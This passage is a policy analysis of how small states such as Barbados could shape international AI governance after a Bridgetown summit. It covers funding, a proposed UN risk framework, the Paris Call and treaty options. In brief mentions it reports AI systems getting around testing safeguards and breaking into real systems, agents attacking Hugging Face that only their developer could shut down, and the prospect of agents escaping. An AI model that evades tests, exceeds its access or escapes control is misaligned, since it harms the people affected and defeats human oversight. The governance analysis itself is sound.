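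African institutions are further along with a regional scheme. Whitehead (2026) reported in *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* that the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme were putting their AI 10 Billion Initiative into practice in October, starting with five countries. The 10 billion is the amount they hope to raise, including from others, not money they already have. Guterres had warned in his 2025 report that several AI funds had been announced without clear sources of money. He also found that 48 vulnerable countries outside Africa might receive none of the recent funding.

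Governments and companies at COP31 could sign the *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*, which recognises that small island states need finance, computing capacity and skills to use AI against climate change. Although the pledge is voluntary and creates no new obligations, American technology giants gave it little support, according to *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants* (2026).

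### What participants committed in Bridgetown

The UN had expected pledges at the Bridgetown summit. The published accounts of the day contain no firm financial commitment, meaning one with a named donor, an amount and a date. They report three requests:

- Guterres asked for $3 billion for the Global Fund.
- Participants proposed regional GPU pools without naming anyone who would pay for them.
- The Call to Action asked for more investment in AI capacity in the global South.

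The region's leaders had already decided in July on the CARICOM commission on AI that Mottley mentioned. A company or foundation may also have made an offer that it has not yet announced.

If donors do come forward, the vaccine alliance Gavi offers a way to make their promises harder to break. Governments sign legally binding pledges to pay over 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank sells bonds against those pledges so that Gavi can spend the money early. The scheme nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years. Guterres suggested similar bonds for AI, mainly for large projects such as data centres. They would suit long programmes to train people better than chips, because donors could still be paying for chips ten years after they became obsolete.

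## A voice in the rules: the Call to Action and the proposed risk framework

A regional laboratory and a pool of chips would help Barbados use AI, but would give it no say over how companies test frontier models or what they disclose after an accident. Mottley raised this problem in Bridgetown, saying that small states often lack the opportunity "to share perspective in the rules that affect them", according to allAfrica.

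### Four degrees of influence

A country can be present when others discuss a rule, be heard, have a vote, or be able to enforce the result. Its delegates are heard when another government changes its draft or position in response to them. Its vote counts even if its delegates persuade no one. Enforcing a rule means penalizing whoever breaks it.

Mottley complained about not being heard. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at July's Global Dialogue had never joined a discussion on AI before, but that shows only that they were present, not that they were heard. If each had spoken for three minutes, their speeches would have taken five and a half hours, nearly half of an ordinary two-day UN meeting. Guterres opened that session by describing AI as an experiment on societies "without a plan and without consent", and consent would require at least a vote.

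The same 111 countries would have a majority in the General Assembly, where 97 votes are enough on most subjects even if all 193 members take part. But an Assembly resolution on AI would only be a recommendation, and no company would have to obey it. Barbados's position differs a good deal from one place to another:

| Where | Present | Heard | Vote | Power to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridgetown summit | Yes | Yes, as co-host | None held | No |
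| Global Dialogue | Yes | Possibly | None held | No |
| UN General Assembly | Yes | Possibly | One of 193 | No |
| G20 | Only if invited | Only if invited | No | No |
| Barbados's parliament | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, within Barbados |

Small states have sometimes had more influence than the table suggests. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on the 2025 resolution that created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. The ambassadors of Estonia and El Salvador chaired the first Dialogue, so they had a large say in what its summary included. Mottley's complaint is fair about most small states most of the time, but a few have written parts of the rules for how the UN discusses AI.

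### The text and status of the Call to Action

News reports describe only one request in the Bridgetown Call to Action, for more public and private investment in AI capacity in the global South. Xinhua attributes other requests, such as human control of frontier models, to the participants rather than to the document, though the document may contain them too.

Xinhua reported that the summit issued the text, but neither the agency's English report nor its Chinese one names any government or company that endorsed it. Without a list of names, nobody can later accuse a particular minister or chief executive of breaking a promise. More than 250 people attended, and some may not have agreed with every line.

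The Call to Action has no legal force. The 1969 Vienna Convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law, but governments did not negotiate the Bridgetown text, and the meeting that issued it included companies and universities. Even two friendly governments often avoid legal duties when they negotiate alone. Eleven days before the summit, British and Norwegian ministers agreed to share methods of testing AI, but the UK Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) specifies that the agreement creates no rights or obligations under international or domestic law.

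The Call to Action can be useful to diplomats even without legal force. Any UN member can ask the Secretary-General to circulate a document to the whole General Assembly, so Barbados could write to request this for the Call to Action. Its diplomats could then quote the text in a draft resolution. The request for investment would be more useful with an amount and a date, because even a tiny increase in spending would technically satisfy it as written.

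### What the risk framework would contain

Guterres went further in his own name and asked member states to develop a "globally inclusive and principles-based" framework for managing AI risk within a year, with independent and credible oversight, the Grenada Chronicle reported. That sets a deadline of about 23 November 2027. At the press conference he asked them only to begin discussions, which a government could do without completing a framework.

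He named six elements, according to allAfrica. The examples here are illustrations of what each could mean in practice:

- **Shared safety measures** are precautions that every developer takes, such as isolating an AI agent from the internet while testing whether it can hack.
- **Common approaches to testing** let a laboratory in Trinidad compare its results with one in London.
- **Safeguards and standards** set the level of protection that counts as good enough.
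- **Basic transparency** means that developers disclose known risks and report serious incidents. Guterres also wanted reports of near misses.
- **Independent evaluation and oversight** give the testing of advanced models to people who neither built nor sell them.
- **Support** gives poorer and smaller countries the staff, money and training to apply the rest.

Guterres had argued for common standards all year. In February he warned that incompatible rules would "raise costs, weaken safety, and widen divides", as reported in UN News' *Science-led governance of AI can help power sustainable development* (2026). In July he said that when countries agree on how to test systems and assign responsibility, "safety travels with the technology", according to *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026) from UNRIC, the UN's information office for western Europe.

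Small countries have an especially strong reason to share incident reports. Suppose one kind of AI failure hits a hospital in a small island state about once every ten years. Barbados alone might wait a decade to see its first case. Together, the UN's 40 or so small island states would see about four a year, and they could all learn from each one if they used the same reporting form and definition of a serious incident.

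The word "principles-based" could weaken all this. A principle might be that developers should test for dangerous abilities before releasing a model. A standard would specify which abilities to test for, how many attempts the testers make and what result stops the release. Governments can agree on the principle quickly, but a Barbadian official would need the standard to judge whether a company had complied.

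According to Xinhua's Chinese report, Guterres accepted national differences, and Mottley wanted everyone to be able to act and to preserve global diversity. Too much diversity would make the tests impossible to compare. A sensible compromise would be to use common tests for dangers that are the same everywhere, such as help with hacking, and local tests for language and medical advice.

### How a government could use it

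Three days before the summit, Gill described the framework to reporters. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," he said, according to Global Issues, adding that countries could use it to build their own AI safety infrastructure.

An American document with almost the same name shows how a voluntary framework can gain legal weight. In January 2023 the US standards agency, NIST, published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. An organisation that follows it decides who is responsible for an AI system, lists the ways the system could do harm, measures those risks and then acts on the worst. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 makes it easier for companies to defend themselves against the state's claims if they follow NIST's framework or another recognised one.

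Barbados could do the same with a UN framework. The finance ministry could make the common tests a condition of government contracts, and the health ministry could accept a British laboratory's report on a model instead of repeating the work. Parliament could require banks to report AI incidents on the common form. If Parliament put the framework into law, it should name a dated version. Otherwise, diplomats in New York could change Barbadian law by amending the framework.

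All this would save a small civil service a lot of drafting. But it would do little to constrain companies with no customers or contracts in Barbados, because a voluntary framework gives a government no new powers.

### Who would provide the oversight

Guterres did not name an overseer. The Scientific Panel is the obvious UN candidate, but it has no powers of inspection. Even if the Assembly expanded the panel's mandate, it could not give the experts access to a laboratory in San Francisco without American consent.

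National AI safety institutes have more staff and better access. In 2024, nine countries and the European Union formed an international network of these institutes. The founders included Kenya and Singapore but no Caribbean state. The institutes could probably begin comparing results within a year, which makes them the most realistic choice. But they work for their own governments, so a Barbadian might reasonably ask whether the British institute would publish a finding that embarrassed a company Britain was trying to attract.

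Private evaluators such as METR are more independent of governments, but they usually depend on companies for access. A new international body could be independent of both, though it would need money, staff and member states before it could test anything.

Guterres said the main lesson of the summit was that AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety", allAfrica reported. For that to be a rule, someone would have to be able to delay a release. None of the candidates for that role can do so now except through a national government, and the governments that matter most are in Washington and Beijing.

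### The Norwegian and Finnish call

Some of the framework's ideas had appeared two months earlier in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission signed it on 21 September. They cited AI systems that had got around testing safeguards and broken into real systems, and insisted that AI remain under human direction and control.

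The leaders want companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release, with enough access for qualified outside evaluators. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure countries in every region can get trusted evaluation. They also propose that UN members explore creating an international institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

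The proposed institution goes further than anything in Guterres's framework, but the signatories did not say what the thresholds would be or what states would do once they had gathered. It is also odd to ask companies for "mandatory" testing, since only a government can mandate it.

Half of the 20 countries are small by the Forum of Small States' limit of about 10 million people: Bahrain, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, Norway and Singapore. Only Estonia and Iceland fall under the stricter limit of 1.5 million. Singapore was the only small island developing state on the list, and no Caribbean country was on it. The call stayed open, and by 20 November Gill counted 32 states and the Commission. He did not name the newcomers, so it is unclear whether Barbados was among them.

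Twelve more states signed the Call to Action in 60 days, or one every five days. At that pace, it would reach 64 signatories, Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point, at the end of April 2027. The pace may well slow before then, because the governments that agree most readily tend to sign first.

The Finnish minister said the summit had heeded this call, which is fair on human control of frontier models. But the published accounts of Bridgetown do not show that anyone there adopted the idea of a new institution.

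### The Paris Call

President Macron's Paris Call for AI Security differs from the September text because companies signed it too. He hosted a meeting at the Élysée Palace on 9 November that about 50 people attended, many by video. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) says its signatories all want predictable regulation, rigorous evaluation and quick results on transparency and incident reporting.

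Governments, researchers and developers committed to working on a common way to evaluate frontier models and to publishing non-sensitive results in a standard format in a public repository. Developers also committed to disclosing their models' abilities and known risks, and to building in ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. All three groups committed to improving warnings about serious cyber incidents and losses of control.

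The public repository would be the most useful part for Barbados, because officials there could read test reports without belonging to any membership group. The shutdown promise is also relevant to the July attack on Hugging Face, when only OpenAI could turn off the agents.

The text is weaker on liability. Governments recognise a need to clarify who is responsible for "large-scale damages", including harm that crosses borders. A $10 million theft would be a disaster for a small Barbadian bank, but a French or Canadian lawyer might not consider it large-scale. A Caribbean government in the negotiations could have asked for a definition that accounted for the size of the victim's economy.

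Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticised the declaration as too weak. The declaration contains no shared limits on risk. Google, Meta, China and the United States had not signed it, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion. Many of the developers' promises include phrases such as "where appropriate", which leave the companies room to decide when a promise applies.

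Counts of the signatories differ because governments kept joining. Anadolu Agency's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), a Turkish report based on a statement from the Canadian prime minister's office, lists six states and ten companies and notes that the list would be updated. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on 10 November, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits one of the companies, Japan's Sakana AI.

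Gill counted 17 states and 10 AI developers on 20 November, and Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders on 23 November. One more country and one more company may have signed in between. Macron was also counting people rather than states, so a country such as Finland could be counted twice if both its president and its prime minister signed.

Bahrain, Finland, Norway and Sierra Leone are the small states among the nine on the Dutch list. The smallest, Bahrain, has just over 1.5 million people, and none is in the Caribbean. If Macron persuades large markets to admit only companies that accept these principles, the rule will affect what Barbados can buy, though Barbados has no recorded part in writing it.

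### Whether small states need enforceable rules

The best argument for enforceable rules is that voluntary rules do the least to restrain the powerful. A frontier company that ignores the Paris Call might lose some goodwill, but Barbados cannot fine it for doing so.

Barbados has experienced how voluntary standards can affect weaker countries differently. The Financial Action Task Force, a group of about 40 members, sets anti-money-laundering standards without a treaty. No Caribbean country is a full member, but the group kept Barbados on its grey list, a public list of countries under extra monitoring, from February 2020 to February 2024. Foreign banks are more suspicious of listed countries, so Barbados had a strong reason to change its laws. Large countries can enforce standards this way on small ones, which have no comparable means of doing the same in return. A binding agreement would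 at least put the same duties on both in writing.

Guterres cited the collapse of COP31 the day before. It shows what happens when countries cannot agree, but it is an awkward argument for a treaty, since the governments there already had legal duties under the 1992 climate convention and the Paris Agreement. They failed partly because the talks work by consensus, which lets a few countries block the rest. An AI treaty with the same procedure could fail too.

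Opponents of a treaty also argue that negotiations can last decades, as Malta found with the law of the sea, while AI models change every few months. They add that the United States and China might stay out, and that a treaty without them would cover almost none of the frontier developers.

Standards can spread without a binding agreement. The Basel Committee, a group of banking regulators from 28 jurisdictions, publishes rules on how much capital banks should hold. The rules are not binding, but regulators in more than 100 countries have adopted versions of them, including the central bank of Barbados. Standards can also spread when many governments put the same test into their purchasing contracts. Two months before the summit, Finlay (2026) argued in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* that the roadmap for dealing with AI risks already existed. That argument also favours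 applying current ideas over starting a long negotiation.

The Basel example has a drawback for Mottley, though. Barbados got sound rules but had no say in them, because no Caribbean regulator sits on the committee.

Treaties are also quicker to agree when they cover less. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by late October a convention was in force requiring governments to quickly notify other countries of nuclear accidents that could affect them. The United States, the Soviet Union and China all joined within a few years. The convention did not regulate how anyone built a reactor, which is probably why they could accept it.

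A similar treaty on AI could require a government to warn others when it learns that an agent has escaped or that a model has found a serious weakness in common software. Such a duty seems the best use of binding law for Barbados in the next few years, and it would have covered the cryptography discovery of December 2026. Testing methods change too quickly for a treaty, so they belong in the voluntary framework.

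The main doubt is whether the United States would join. If it firmly refused, even this narrow treaty would be much less valuable, and Barbados would do better to seek private arrangements to receive warnings from Britain and the companies.

### The United States and China

Four days before the summit, President Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). In September 2025 his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies. In February 2026 the United States and Paraguay had cast the only votes against appointing the members of the UN's Scientific Panel, with 117 countries in favour.

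The American position has changed before. In March 2024, under President Biden, American diplomats led the negotiation of the General Assembly's first resolution on AI. Trump's objection, as worded, also might not cover a framework that is "not regulation", though it would almost certainly cover a body that could inspect American companies.

The Chinese government speaks much more warmly about the UN. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 declared that countries have equal rights to develop and use AI whatever their size, and supported discussing a new international institution within the UN. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and Chinese officials suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. China also voted for the Panel's members.

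The line about equal rights is close to Mottley's own position. But the Chinese government also stresses each country's sovereignty over its own AI, which fits poorly with allowing foreign inspectors into Chinese laboratories. No Chinese leader appeared on the Paris Call or on the first list of names on the Norwegian and Finnish call. Small states would get a friendlier hearing from China than from the United States, but not necessarily more information about how Chinese companies test their models.

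In September Guterres urged the two rival governments to cooperate, warning that the world could not afford a "race to the bottom on AI safety", according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026). Each government fears that rules will slow its own companies more than the other's. Common tests would help, because neither side can trust a promise it cannot check.

### After the summit

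The Security Council, where Guterres took his case the next day, can make decisions that bind every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto them.

On 30 November Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The proposal overlaps heavily with Guterres's framework, but Bridgetown probably did not inspire it, because Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reported on 9 November, two weeks before the summit, that Britain wanted to take international AI standards to the G20.

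The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. The United States and China both belong, which is its great advantage, but no Caribbean state does. If the G20 agrees on a text first and then brings it to the UN, most small states will see it too late to change much.

However, the host can invite guests. Burnham met Mottley three weeks before the summit, and she could ask him to invite CARICOM's chair to the preparatory meetings, where officials write most of the text, as well as to the leaders' summit.

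No government is publicly known to have proposed a General Assembly resolution to start talks on the risk framework. The last comparable effort suggests a year is tight. World leaders promised a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI in September 2024, and their diplomats took 11 months to agree on how the two would work. The Panel's members took up their posts about six months after that. Guterres's successor may also have other priorities.

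The next Global Dialogue, in New York in 2027, will be the best opportunity for small states to influence the framework before the deadline. The UN plans to hold it alongside a yearly forum on science and technology that usually meets in May, which would leave about six months for negotiation. New York also suits small countries because nearly all of them have a permanent mission there, while some have none in Geneva. Before then, CARICOM's new commission on AI could draft a short common form for reporting incidents and a short definition of serious harm that accounts for a country's size.
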